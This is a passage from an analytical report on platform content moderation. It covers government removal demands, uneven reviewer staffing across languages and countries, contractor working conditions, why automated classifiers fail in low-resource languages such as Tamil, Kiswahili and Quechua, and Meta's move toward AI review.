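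X complied with nearly 71% of governments' removal requests, including 68% of just over 9,000 from Turkey, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The compliance rate combines several kinds of action, according to X's *Law No. 5651*, so a reader can't tell how often X merely hid a post in Turkey. X's report also doesn't specify what the Turkish requests were about, as Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X* points out. A company that removed mostly scams could therefore have the same rate as one that removed mostly jokes about the president.

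### Notices, counts and a shared code

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. It has guidelines on how members should handle government demands. Under these guidelines, companies should ask governments to put demands in writing and state the legal basis, interpret the demands narrowly, challenge them where appropriate, and tell users on whose authority they blocked content. Google and Meta are members.

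Google told Amnesty International that it requires officials to give each video's URL, the law it allegedly breaks and the point in the video where it does so. Vietnamese-speaking reviewers then check each video. This may stop careless requests, but YouTube still restricted most of the more than 3,000 videos that officials asked it to remove, making them unavailable in Vietnam. Those videos mainly criticized the Communist Party and its officials. The procedure checks whether a video breaks Vietnamese law, so it does little to protect criticism that the law forbids.

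User notices have improved more clearly. In 2020, Facebook told people only that it had limited access to their post in Vietnam "due to local legal restrictions," according to Radio Free Asia's *RFA Posts Citing Critics of Vietnam Government Cut From Facebook*. The next year, in *Öcalan's Isolation*, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's mistaken removal of an Instagram post that mentioned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Board recommended that Meta tell users whether a removal came from a government request, a breach of Meta's rules or a government's claim that the post broke national law.

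The Board considers this recommendation implemented. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta restricted over 18 million items on Facebook because of government claims under local law and notified nearly all the users affected, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025). In most cases Meta now names the authority that made the request, though not in India, Brazil, Hong Kong, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina or Costa Rica, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. These figures are weaker evidence about removals under Meta's own rules, because they do not separate removals prompted by governments from those prompted by users. OpenAI has promised a similar notice when an answer omits something because of local law.

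The Board had less success in getting counts of government requests. In the Öcalan case, it also asked Meta to publish how many requests cited Meta's own rules rather than national law, and what came of them. It made related recommendations in *Shared Al Jazeera Post*, about a news item on tensions between Israel and Palestinians, and in *UK Drill Music*, about a rap video. London's police had asked Meta to review the video, and Meta removed it under its own rules as a veiled threat. The Board asked Meta for a formal, transparent process covering all government requests, including those not based on any law.

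In its December 2025 update on Israel and Palestine, Meta (2025) said it still could not publish counts of posts removed under its own rules at governments' request. It was developing a reliable way to record the requests, which arrive in many formats. This is a real difficulty, since a police officer's email and a court order may go to different teams. But the Board had first asked for these counts in 2021, and Meta could presumably have required officials to use a standard form, given that it can count 27 million gambling blocks.

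Three months later, Meta marked the group of three recommendations as partly implemented and complete, with no further updates to come. It cited its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a separate report for Turkey and its published case studies. The EU reports include a count of government requests based on Meta's own rules, but Meta still publishes no such count for Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, where it is probably needed more. Meta has published this detail largely where regulators require it, which suggests that a reporting law can achieve more than a voluntary promise.

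### Should a platform comply?

The strongest practical reason to comply is that people can't use a blocked platform. Facebook had over 65 million users in Vietnam in 2020, and the slowdown came as the pandemic was making them more dependent on it. Trang helped run pages with more than a million followers. If Facebook had refused and been blocked, he would have lost that audience as well as the right to name two politicians.

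Companies also have a general duty to obey the law where they operate, and their staff can suffer if they don't, a risk that outsiders who urge them to resist don't share. Indian authorities have raided Twitter's office in Delhi, as Tworek notes in an account of the government's removal requests.

Facebook told Amnesty International that the 834 items it restricted in early 2020 were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions that people in Vietnam had posted. This is a poor defense because nobody would expect a government to censor everyday posts such as birthday photos, and the few posts it does select may be the ones that citizens most need to see. The number also excludes anything that Trang and others decided not to write.

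Human Rights Watch argued that giving in to Vietnam would teach other governments how to get what they wanted. Thailand threatened Facebook four months later, but governments had pressured the company long before this, so the timing is weak evidence. Vietnam's own later demands are better evidence. Compliance kept Facebook available there, but in August 2026 the ministry was still threatening to restrict Meta's services, and it was now asking for changes to an algorithm as well as the removal of posts.

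Facebook and Amnesty International also read the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights differently. Facebook cited the principle that companies should obey local law and, when it conflicts with human rights, seek ways to honor those rights. Amnesty replied that the responsibility to respect human rights exists over and above national law. Neither principle settles whether a company should give up 23 pages to keep its service running.

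The case for complying is strongest when the threat is serious and the company hides a specific post, only in the country concerned, and tells its author who asked. It is much weaker for a secret list of officials, which applies to posts nobody has written yet and which users cannot see or challenge. Human Rights Watch also thought that other companies and the US government should have supported Facebook more openly, so that Vietnam would face consequences for the slowdown. Meta still has no office in Vietnam, according to Alam, so the police have no local office staff to arrest, but in 2020 the government needed only to switch off some servers to pressure Facebook.

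## Who reviewed the posts, and in which languages?

Governments ask platforms to restrict only a small share of all posts. How a platform handles the rest can depend on whether it has reviewers who can read them, and platforms have spread their reviewers very unevenly among countries and languages.

Facebook's choices are the best documented. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave US regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, and a group of news organizations obtained redacted copies. The documents record how a wealthy company decided which countries to give lower priority, though they are too old to show how Meta works today.

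### Countries in tiers

At the end of 2019, the employees responsible for preventing harm on Facebook met to plan for the coming year's elections. They had sorted the world's countries into four tiers, according to Platformer's *The tier list*.

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards to analyze activity, alerts to local election officials |
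| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with fewer resources for enforcing the rules, and for alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Review of election-related posts only if moderators brought them to the team's attention |

Facebook did not publish its criteria, so nobody outside the company could dispute a country's place on the list.

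The arrangement for the lowest tier was weak because Facebook relied most on moderators to flag problems in the countries where it probably had the fewest who could read the language. Suppose the imaginary kingdom, surely a tier-three country, is electing a parliament, and a false post says that voting has moved to Thursday. Facebook's election team will look at the post if a moderator passes it on, but a moderator who can't read the language won't know that it is about the election.

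Facebook could not always read the languages of top-tier countries either. India was in tier zero, but Facebook was short of people and software that could handle Hindi and Bengali. As a result, its reviewers never caught a Hindu nationalist organization's hate speech against Muslims, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*.

In 2020, 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went toward the United States and 16% toward the rest of the world, including India, France and Italy, according to an internal summary described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*. The American election that year may explain part of the imbalance, but most of Facebook's users live outside the United States. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, replied that the company had made progress, had hired more people with language and country expertise,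 and had native speakers reviewing posts in over 70 languages. Both figures could be accurate, since a company can have reviewers for 70 languages and still do most of its work in one.

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, gave Platformer a better defense. The UN's Guiding Principles ask companies to consider how widespread and severe a harm is and whether they can remedy it, so Facebook put more resources where it thought the danger was greatest. That is reasonable, since no company can prepare equally for every election. But to rank dangers, a company has to know about them, which takes people who understand the country. By December 2020, Facebook had managed to place language experts in only six of ten tier-one countries and in no tier-two country at all. (Tier one had contained five countries a year earlier, so Facebook had either lengthened the list or was using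 a different one.)

Sissons also pointed out that even the United Nations has only six official languages. This comparison is less convincing because the UN mostly publishes its own documents, whereas Facebook invites everyone to post and then has to judge what they wrote.

Cost influenced the work too. In a May 2019 note, Facebook announced that it would make hate speech harder to report, to reduce the burden on reviewers. It would also automatically close some reports without resolving them, including reports of posts that few people had seen. According to the note, reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports, and the company was exceeding its budget for outside reviewers. Closing reports on little-seen posts probably works against small languages, because a slur in the kingdom's language might reach every reed cutter in the country and still have a tiny audience by Facebook's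 standards.

### Waiting for a crisis

A policy lead at an American platform told Elswah and colleagues that the company used a "coverage model" for languages such as Tamil. The policy team considered tailoring enforcement to a language only during a crisis or when a government pressed the company to deal with particular events. When a language came up, the team relied on machine translation. Many of the policy staff the researchers interviewed had no expertise in the languages of the regions they were responsible for.

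Under this model, a government can get the policy team to look into a language more easily than the people who speak it can. If the kingdom's ministry complains about jokes, the team will look into the kingdom's language that week. The reed cutters have been reporting the same slur for years, but the team may not look into their language until there is a riot.

By then it is late to start. A Facebook note on countries at risk of violence estimated that building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year after the company made a country a priority. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with ongoing violence and using quicker tools where violence was temporary. It also included a complaint about the burden of crisis work. Within a few months, colleagues had asked the employees who wrote it to "firefight" an Indian election, clashes in Bangladesh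 and protests in Pakistan.

According to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023), which draws on Haugen's documents, Facebook's chief technology officer asked staff what was slowing them down. One employee replied that something had to fail, often spectacularly, before anyone took an interest in fixing it, because "we reward heroes more than" those who make heroism unnecessary. Nearly 900 colleagues liked the comment.

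The comment was about the company in general, but it fits the coverage model well. Suppose an employee spends a year compiling Tamil slurs and finding good reviewers, and no violence follows. Nobody can tell whether the work prevented any. A colleague who deletes 10,000 inflammatory posts during a riot can cite that number in a performance review. New America also found several employees complaining that Facebook favored problems it could quantify. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, looked for government-backed influence operations on top of her normal job, and when she asked for more support, the company told her it couldn't spare the resources.

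### Hired through a contractor

Someone who had watched Facebook develop told Elswah and colleagues that college students reviewed posts in the company's early days. As platforms grew, they turned to outsourcing companies that already provided customer service and technical support. These companies could supply large teams quickly, often in countries with low wages and weak labor protections.

Four contractors dominated the market in the languages the researchers studied. Teleperformance and Majorel handled Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua for Meta and TikTok, from offices in Tunisia, Morocco, Kenya and Peru. Concentrix reviewed Maghrebi Arabic for TikTok in Tunisia, and Sama reviewed Kiswahili for Meta in Kenya. Teleperformance later bought Majorel. The researchers couldn't identify the contractors for Tamil, because neither the moderators nor the platforms' representatives would name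 them.

Many recruits did not know what job they were applying for. Advertisements described it as "customer service" or "data annotation," and some applicants thought they would be making content. In East Africa, applicants had to pass an English test and an interview, but interviewers asked few, if any, questions about the region whose posts the applicants would judge. A counselor might ask about their resilience without telling them about the graphic material they would see.

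Training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities. It ended with a dialect test and a policy test, both of which reviewers called easy. After training, they had to review 700 to 1,000 posts a day. Assuming an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per post. Reviewers who fell behind got lower performance scores and earned less. In some offices, time spent recovering from a disturbing video counted against the one-hour break.

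Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), by contrast, describes extensive training, regular testing and contracts that require vendors to provide good pay, benefits and psychological support, including a program available around the clock. The accounts may differ partly because conditions vary between offices, or between Meta and TikTok, whose reviewers the researchers also interviewed. But a reviewer with 900 posts left to check may have no time to use the support a contract requires.

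Some reviewers have gone to court. In 2022 a moderator in Kenya accused Meta of human trafficking through its staffing partner. The moderator alleged that the partner had lured people to the country with advertisements that did not mention Facebook or graphic material. In another case, moderators sued Meta for union busting, and in June 2023 a Kenyan court ordered the company to offer them mental health care. The trafficking claim is an allegation, but its description of the advertisements matches what reviewers told Elswah and colleagues.

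These conditions affect users as well as workers. A reviewer who checks whether "old goat" is an insult will fall behind a colleague who guesses. Secrecy makes checking harder, because reviewers can't freely discuss the work with friends or family who might know the phrase. Interviews cannot show how many wrong decisions come from haste, but paying reviewers by volume gives them a reason to hurry even when a post needs thought. The researchers recommend judging reviewers more on accuracy.

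This directly affects AI companies because the outsourcing firms' workers increasingly label data, including training data for large language models. When workers make hurried guesses, the models can learn from them.

### Reviewing another country's posts

Platforms often assumed that anyone who spoke a language could review every variety of it. They assigned videos from the Gulf to Tunisians, who knew the dialect and culture less well. Contractors hired local people to avoid dealing with visas, so most Kiswahili reviewers were Kenyans, and they reviewed most Tanzanian posts as well. A Kenyan might easily misread "shoga" when a Tanzanian used it as a friendly term.

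Reviewers in East Africa also received English posts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In Peru, a reviewer hired for Quechua also handled Spanish posts from across South America. Some varieties of Quechua differ greatly from each other, and speakers spell the same word in several ways because they mostly use the language in speech. One major company only brought in reviewers who spoke indigenous languages a few years ago, and Elswah and colleagues couldn't find out who, if anyone, had reviewed Quechua posts before then.

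The strangest arrangement was for Tamil posts, which the platform machine-translated into English and gave to reviewers recruited for their English, without telling them the original language. Reviewers who didn't know that a post had been translated from Tamil had no reason to doubt the English, suspect that an odd phrase was an idiom, or ask a Tamil speaker about it. They would read the goat joke as a complaint about an old goat's fear of bridges, or as a plain insult to the king.

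Arabic has the most alarming numbers. An Associated Press story on Haugen's documents, carried by MPR News, reports that most of Facebook's Arabic moderators were Moroccan, although Arabic has about 30 dialects, and that some relied on Google Translate. According to one internal report, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time." This presumably means that 77% of their terrorism flags were wrong, since flagging 77% of all harmless posts would have removed most Arabic content from Facebook.

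Dialect can't account for all of those mistakes. Facebook's list of dangerous organizations includes Hamas and Hezbollah, and merely mentioning a listed group could be grounds for removal, so even a fluent reviewer would have deleted harmless posts. Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. Users are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong, so the error rate among all Arabic removals was probably lower.

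The internal documents recommended hiring more moderators from underrepresented Arab countries and giving them only posts in dialects they knew. Facebook told the Associated Press that over the previous two years it had invested in recruiting people who knew local dialects, and that it still had "more work to do" on Arabic.

### Reviewers per language in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year on how they moderate, including how many moderators they have for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first reports in a standard format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale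 medier, tech og demokrati, compiles the figures of eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

None of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram, which share reviewers, covered 23, as did YouTube. TikTok covered 22, Snapchat 13, LinkedIn 12, X 9 and Pinterest 8. X had one moderator for Irish and none for Polish.

For Facebook, it is possible to work out how these numbers compare with the number of users. The table divides the reviewers in the Danish compilation by the users whom Meta reported for each country in the first half of 2025. (Facebook's total in the EU barely changed between the two periods.)

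| Language | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Facebook users, in millions | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 61 | 3.3 | 18 |
| German (Germany and Austria) | 659 | 37.1 | 18 |
| Czech | 91 | 6.6 | 14 |
| Italian | 433 | 36.5 | 12 |
| Swedish | 63 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Danish | 25 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Polish | 126 | 24.5 | 5 |
| Lithuanian | 8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Latvian | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |

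German has about nine times as many reviewers per user as Latvian. A language's size explains only part of the pattern, since Slovak has about as many reviewers per user as German, and Polish has fewer than Danish. Wealth doesn't explain it either, because Slovak has more reviewers per user than Danish even though Slovakia is poorer than Denmark. Meta may have reasons for these differences, such as the amount of hate speech in each language, but the figures don't include them.

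The rate per million also makes small teams look better than they are. Two Latvian reviewers who each worked 40 hours a week and never overlapped would cover less than half of the week. If one fell ill, the other would decide alone what over a million people could post. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material that needs no language skills, such as nudity, but they can't review posts that require knowledge of Latvian, such as jokes.

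Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati contrasts Meta's two reviewers for Latvian with 2,961 for Spanish and 1,923 for Portuguese. This comparison is misleading because Meta says its Spanish and Portuguese teams cover posts from around the world, and many of these reviewers are presumably reading posts from Mexico and Brazil. Portugal has only 7.8 million Facebook users, so it would have almost 250 reviewers per million users if the whole Portuguese team reviewed posts from there.

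Moderator coverage in Spanish and Portuguese looks much worse once their worldwide audience is included. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the reported number of moderators for each language at six platforms with independent estimates of how much people post in that language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Moderators per unit of content is a better measure than moderators per user, because moderators review posts and some populations post more than others.

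Even the official counts call for caution. Companies can list a moderator under a language if the person has reached B2, the fourth of six levels on a European language scale. Someone at that level can follow a news article but may not know affectionate insults, such as calling a grandfather an old goat. The reports rarely specify whether a moderator works full time or a few hours a month, and some platforms count a person who speaks three languages three times. The Danish compilation lists more English-speaking moderators at X (1,088) than moderators in total (1,059).

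Changes over time within one platform are probably more reliable than comparisons between platforms. TikTok had 27 moderators for Danish in 2023 and 11 in the second half of 2025, while Snapchat went from 15 to 56. Snapchat now has about 21 moderators per million Danish users, compared with seven at TikTok and three at YouTube. YouTube's rate is lower partly because it counts accounts instead of people.

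The newest reports cover the first half of 2026. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 to 5,900, according to Social Media Today, so the table may include reviewers who have since left. Meta is replacing part of this work with AI. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, slightly more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than in October 2024, as calculated in Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

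### What platforms don't disclose elsewhere

The EU's requirement covers only its 24 official languages, while Meta reviews posts in over 80. For posts from the EU in other languages, such as Tamil posts from Paris, Meta says only that it has "additional language-based content reviewers." Its report lists one reviewer for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but gives no figure for Tamil or Kiswahili, which have far more.

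Arabic may be a partial exception. It is not an official EU language, but the comparison of moderators per unit of content includes it, so at least one platform has presumably published more than the EU requires.

Extending the EU's table to every language would help, but it would not reveal the problem that reviewers in Tunis and Nairobi described. A company could truthfully report 500 reviewers for Arabic even if 400 were Moroccans reading posts from Iraq. A more useful report would list which countries reviewers know and which countries' posts they review, along with their hours and the number of posts they handle. Platforms must already have much of this information, since they route the posts and time the reviewers to the second.

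## Why did automated moderation fail in low-resource languages?

Most posts never reach a human reviewer, so software determines whether they stay up. For low-resource languages, developers have often trained that software on text very different from what people post, and they designed many of its parts for English.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts who build or study automated moderation systems, mainly for Tamil, Swahili (Kiswahili), Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Twelve worked at universities, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Interviews can show how an error arises, but not how many errors each cause produces. Many of the experts would benefit from the funding and data access they ask for, but their examples are specific enough for other speakers of the languages to check.

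### Too few examples

To build a hate speech classifier, a company needs posts that people have labeled as hateful or harmless. English has many of these. A researcher in Peru said that a new Quechua dataset is often the first of its kind, and that labeling takes months because the labelers are volunteers. Better-resourced languages can have gaps too. In 2021, Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Hebrew.

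Where labeled posts are scarce, companies use whatever text exists. For Quechua, this has included outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. One company used an old Arabic dictionary because it had so little Maghrebi text. Tamil has plenty of government documents and classical literature, but Elswah and colleagues point out that Tamil speakers often post in a spoken form that differs from formal written Tamil. A classifier that learned a language from the Bible would miss meanings that words have only in everyday speech.

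Old training text also lacks new insults. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used "madoadoa," meaning "spots," to stir up hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to words from a popular song, such as "sipangwi," which means "I am not told what to do." A researcher described this change but could not study it properly because he had no access to posts from either period.

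The platforms have those posts, and their own staff can use them easily, but outsiders have found it increasingly difficult to get them. Meta, X and Reddit have blocked the tools that researchers used to collect posts, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its service for tracking public posts. TikTok gives research access only to people in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said that companies became more protective of their data after ChatGPT came out because they were competing to build their own language models.

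Platforms also cite privacy, a real concern, as a reason not to share data. But Shahid and colleagues note that medical companies already share anonymized trial data with vetted researchers through a project at Yale, so privacy does not require a total ban on sharing. A company may employ nobody who knows the slurs in its posts, yet researchers who do know them often can't get those posts.

Companies could pay local experts to close this gap, but small AI firms said that large technology companies wanted their tools and datasets only for free. A Quechua linguist recalled that when their group contacted Google, the company proposed that they work as volunteers.

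### Dialects, mixed languages and spelling

A classifier can learn the wrong meaning of a word even from a well-labeled dataset. One expert cited "mathikkalla," which means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. People from different regions will label a post containing this word differently. Developers usually merge their labels into one, so the classifier learns one region's meaning and applies it to everyone.

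Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Tamil speakers often combine Tamil with English and write both in Latin letters, which is called Tanglish. A platform has to identify a post's language before it can send the post to the right classifier or reviewer, so even a good Tamil classifier doesn't help if the post is sent elsewhere. The available tools confuse Tanglish with mixtures of English and Kannada or Telugu, two related Indian languages, and often label Swahili or Tamil in Latin letters as English.

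Software also has trouble dividing words correctly in some languages. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, usually by keeping together letters that often appear together in its training text. This works well for English, which has a huge amount of text and fairly simple words. Quechua, however, builds long words from meaningful parts. "Rimanqakuma" (they will definitely speak), for instance, combines "rima" (speak), "nqa" (the future) and "kuma" (emphasis). With little Quechua to learn from, the software splits such words in the wrong places and the model receives meaningless fragments. The Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokenizer that followed the language's grammar.

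Older systems also shorten words to their roots, so that "beautiful" and "beautify" both count as "beauty." In Tamil, this step can turn a word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, into a root meaning "sprout," and the classifier then misses it. People also stretch both "amma" ("mother") and "ama" ("yes") into "aammaa," the first in slurs and the second out of enthusiasm. Software that standardizes spelling can choose the wrong word and miss the slur. Large language models generally skip these steps, so such errors should matter less now, though most still split words into pieces based on frequency.

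Some users misspell words deliberately to get past filters. Elswah and colleagues found Tamil users who put asterisks or spaces inside words or reversed the order of the characters. Users in the Maghreb wrote Arabic without its dots and used a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Many of them did this because they believed platforms were removing legitimate posts. Wrongful removals can therefore make a language harder for software to read, and people who post slurs can use the same tricks.

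### Meanings borrowed from English

A platform without a good classifier for a language can translate posts and judge the translations. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Linguists and developers who work on Quechua were surprised, because they thought the technology was not ready.

Translation software, like classifiers, has too few examples to learn from. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate handled an outdated form of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English, better than the current one. Tanzanian researchers complained that it favored Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili.

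Automatic translation can fail badly even in a major language like Portuguese. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, people commented that the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro was a "futuro presidiário," or future prisoner. Meta's automatic translation rendered this as "future president," according to court filings by his opponent's campaign, described in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The Portuguese words for "prisoner" and "president" look similar, and a classifier given only the translation would have mistaken the insult for an endorsement.

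An accurate translation can still mislead a classifier that learned what counts as offensive from American examples. When Kenyan researchers tried Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is, it applied the American meanings of "dawg" and "fat." Americans call their friends "dawg," but a Kenyan would find it disrespectful. "Fat" is an insult in the United States but can be a compliment in parts of Africa. An employee at Meta described a similar problem with "Allahu Akbar" (God is great). Arabic speakers use the phrase in everyday joy and sorrow, but models trained on Western news associate it with terrorism.

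Local labelers can catch insults that a list compiled abroad omits. A Tamil researcher worked with feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who recognized "shuttlecock" as a slur for Muslim women in burqas. They also labeled some comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as harassment, because Indian women receive them from strangers. Male gig workers would probably have labeled those comments harmless. But the same words are harmless between spouses, so a classifier would also need information about who was writing to whom, which more labeled sentences can't provide.

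More training data would not have fixed every failure. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research in which classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, even though English has more training data than any other language. The people who labeled the training tweets had misread the dialect. Labelers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Platforms could try this inexpensive remedy in any language with dialects.

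### Why both kinds of error rise together

To see how much a weak classifier matters, suppose people post a million times in a language with plenty of data and a million times in the kingdom's language. In each language, 0.5% of posts break the rules, so 5,000 should come down and 995,000 should stay up. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of allowed posts that it removes by mistake.

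| | Language with plenty of data | The kingdom's language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 500 | 2,500 |
| Allowed posts wrongly removed | 995 | 9,950 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 82% | 20% |

In the kingdom, moderation misses five times as many violations and wrongly removes ten times as many posts. Four out of five removals are mistakes, even with a false positive rate of 1%, because there are 199 allowed posts for every one that breaks the rules.

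Both errors rise because a classifier gives each post a score and the platform removes everything above a threshold. If the weak classifier scores the affectionate "old goat" joke at 0.8 and the slur against reed cutters at 0.3, a platform with a threshold of 0.7 will remove the joke and leave the slur up. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the slur, but also remove the joke and thousands of other harmless posts. Raising it to 0.85 would keep the joke up but let even more slurs through. No threshold can get both posts right, because the classifier scores the joke higher than the slur, and it has to learn what the words mean to correct that order.

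A company could hide all this by reporting the weak classifier's accuracy. The classifier misjudges 12,450 posts in a million, which makes it 98.8% accurate, but a program that never removed anything would be 99.5% accurate. Shahid and colleagues therefore want regulators to make platforms report recall and precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) for low-resource languages.

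### What users experienced

Platforms don't publish those numbers for the languages in the interviews, so the best available evidence comes from users. Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent users, and 41% said they had had content removed or restricted. The share was 22% among Kiswahili users, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic users, 42% among Quechua users and 58% among Tamil users.

These are self-reports, not measured error rates, and some users may not have noticed a restriction. The survey also doesn't show whether restrictions came from classifiers, reviewers or government demands. Tamil users may have lost more posts because the moderation software worked less well in Tamil, because they posted more about politics, or because Indian authorities asked for more removals.

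The figure for Kiswahili may be low because the classifier recognizes very little and therefore removes very little. About 76% of Kiswahili respondents worried about the spread of hate speech in their region, nearly as many as among Tamil respondents. Sabadin and colleagues tested moderation software and found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated if the company reports only false positives. However, Kiswahili users whose posts were removed often thought they had broken the platform's rules, so many of those removals may have been correct.

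Two-thirds of the Tamil users whose content was removed thought the platform was trying to silence them. They may sometimes have been right, but they had no way to tell deliberate silencing from a removal caused by a misread word.

### One classifier for many rulebooks

Large language models could remove one old obstacle to local rules. A traditional classifier learns a fixed category, such as one company's definition of hate speech, from thousands of labeled posts. To change the definition, or use a different one in another country, the company has to label more posts and train the classifier again.

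In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that takes a written policy with each post and determines whether the post violates the policy. The company changes the rule by editing the policy text.

It is difficult to train such a model to apply the given policy rather than a preexisting standard for what looks hateful. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote policies for hate speech, harassment, drug sales and four other subjects, in versions that ranged from very permissive to very strict. They then trained the model on contradictory examples, in which the same post appeared many times with a different correct answer depending on the policy, so a model that ignored the policy could not do well.

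This only works if the policies are clear. To find vague wording, the researchers had a language model reword each policy, then had an AI tool label the same posts under both versions. A person reviewed each post where the two labels differed, and the team revised the policy until the labels closely matched. A platform could use the same method on its own rules before giving them to reviewers.

On the researchers' own hate speech test, CoPE caught 93% of violations, and 89% of the posts it flagged were violations. Its combined score on these measures was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. On a hate speech test built by others, both models scored 84%. CoPE did worse on harassment, where 69% of the posts it flagged were violations.

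A platform could give a model like this one policy for the kingdom, which allows mockery of royalty and explains that "old goat" is affectionate, and a different policy for the neighboring republic. TikTok could apply its separate rules on khat for Kenya and Tanzania by giving the model two documents, without retraining it.

But Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only in English, so nobody knows how well it would apply those rules to Swahili. CoPE makes it easy to use different rules, but applying them still depends on how well it handles the language. Someone who knows the kingdom still has to add "old goat" to the policy, and the model still has to recognize the phrase when it is misspelled. Local bans also become as easy to add as local exemptions, so a government that wants jokes about the king removed needs only to add a paragraph. The researchers acknowledge this danger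 and suggest license terms that forbid mass surveillance, but such terms seem unlikely to stop a government.

### Meta moves its reviews to AI

Meta has publicly gone furthest toward replacing human reviewers. In March 2026, it said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

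The announcement also promised that the systems could adapt to regional code words, slang and "cultural nuance." But covering the languages of 98% of people online may mean only that the systems produce some answer in each. Sabadin and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of one open moderation model say it covers 119 languages, but that such models rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data.

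According to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The 90% target for the end of the year seems to be a share of the work, not of staff as the headline says, and to cover only some content. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) refers to specific content "formats," whereas Wallace refers to "violation categories." The difference matters for small languages because software can often recognize a fake shop from its logo and web address, but it has to understand the words to judge hate speech.

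Meta was cutting staff at the same time. In May it announced 8,000 layoffs, including some on the teams that deal with harmful content, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, an internet rights advocacy group. APC fears that the cuts will do the most damage in countries where online abuse has led to violence.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) describes a November 25 Guardian story in which employees complained about errors outside English. They also said that the tools quickly removed legitimate posts and that some teams had lost half their staff. The article also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That increase may be partly due to more people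 reporting cases to the group.

In a reply quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta cited averages of 13% fewer mistakes than people made and 10% more violations found. None of Meta's figures is broken down by language, whether the March results, the June share of reviews or the November averages. In the invented example, suppose the kingdom's language accounts for one post in every hundred and the good classifier handles the rest. Recall for the whole platform is then 89.6% instead of 90%, and the false positive rate is 0.109% instead of 0.1%. Nobody could tell from those totals that most removals in the kingdom are mistakes.

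The employees' complaints are also limited evidence, because staff mostly hear about decisions that went wrong. The AI may be an improvement in some neglected languages, because platforms staffed them so badly. A model that handles Tamil moderately well could easily outperform a reviewer who sees only a machine translation. Meta could settle the question by publishing its test results for each language.

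### What tests in each language show

Independent tests from 2026 report results by language, and they show that language models still perform worse in low-resource languages. None of the tests included Meta's systems.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. The simplest was a list of keywords, and the most advanced were two current guard models, which are language models that screen text for harmful content. The tests used pairs of sentences that share a word but differ in meaning. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, but a bully can use the same word as an insult. The researchers measured how reliably each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones, then compared each system with a typical native speaker.

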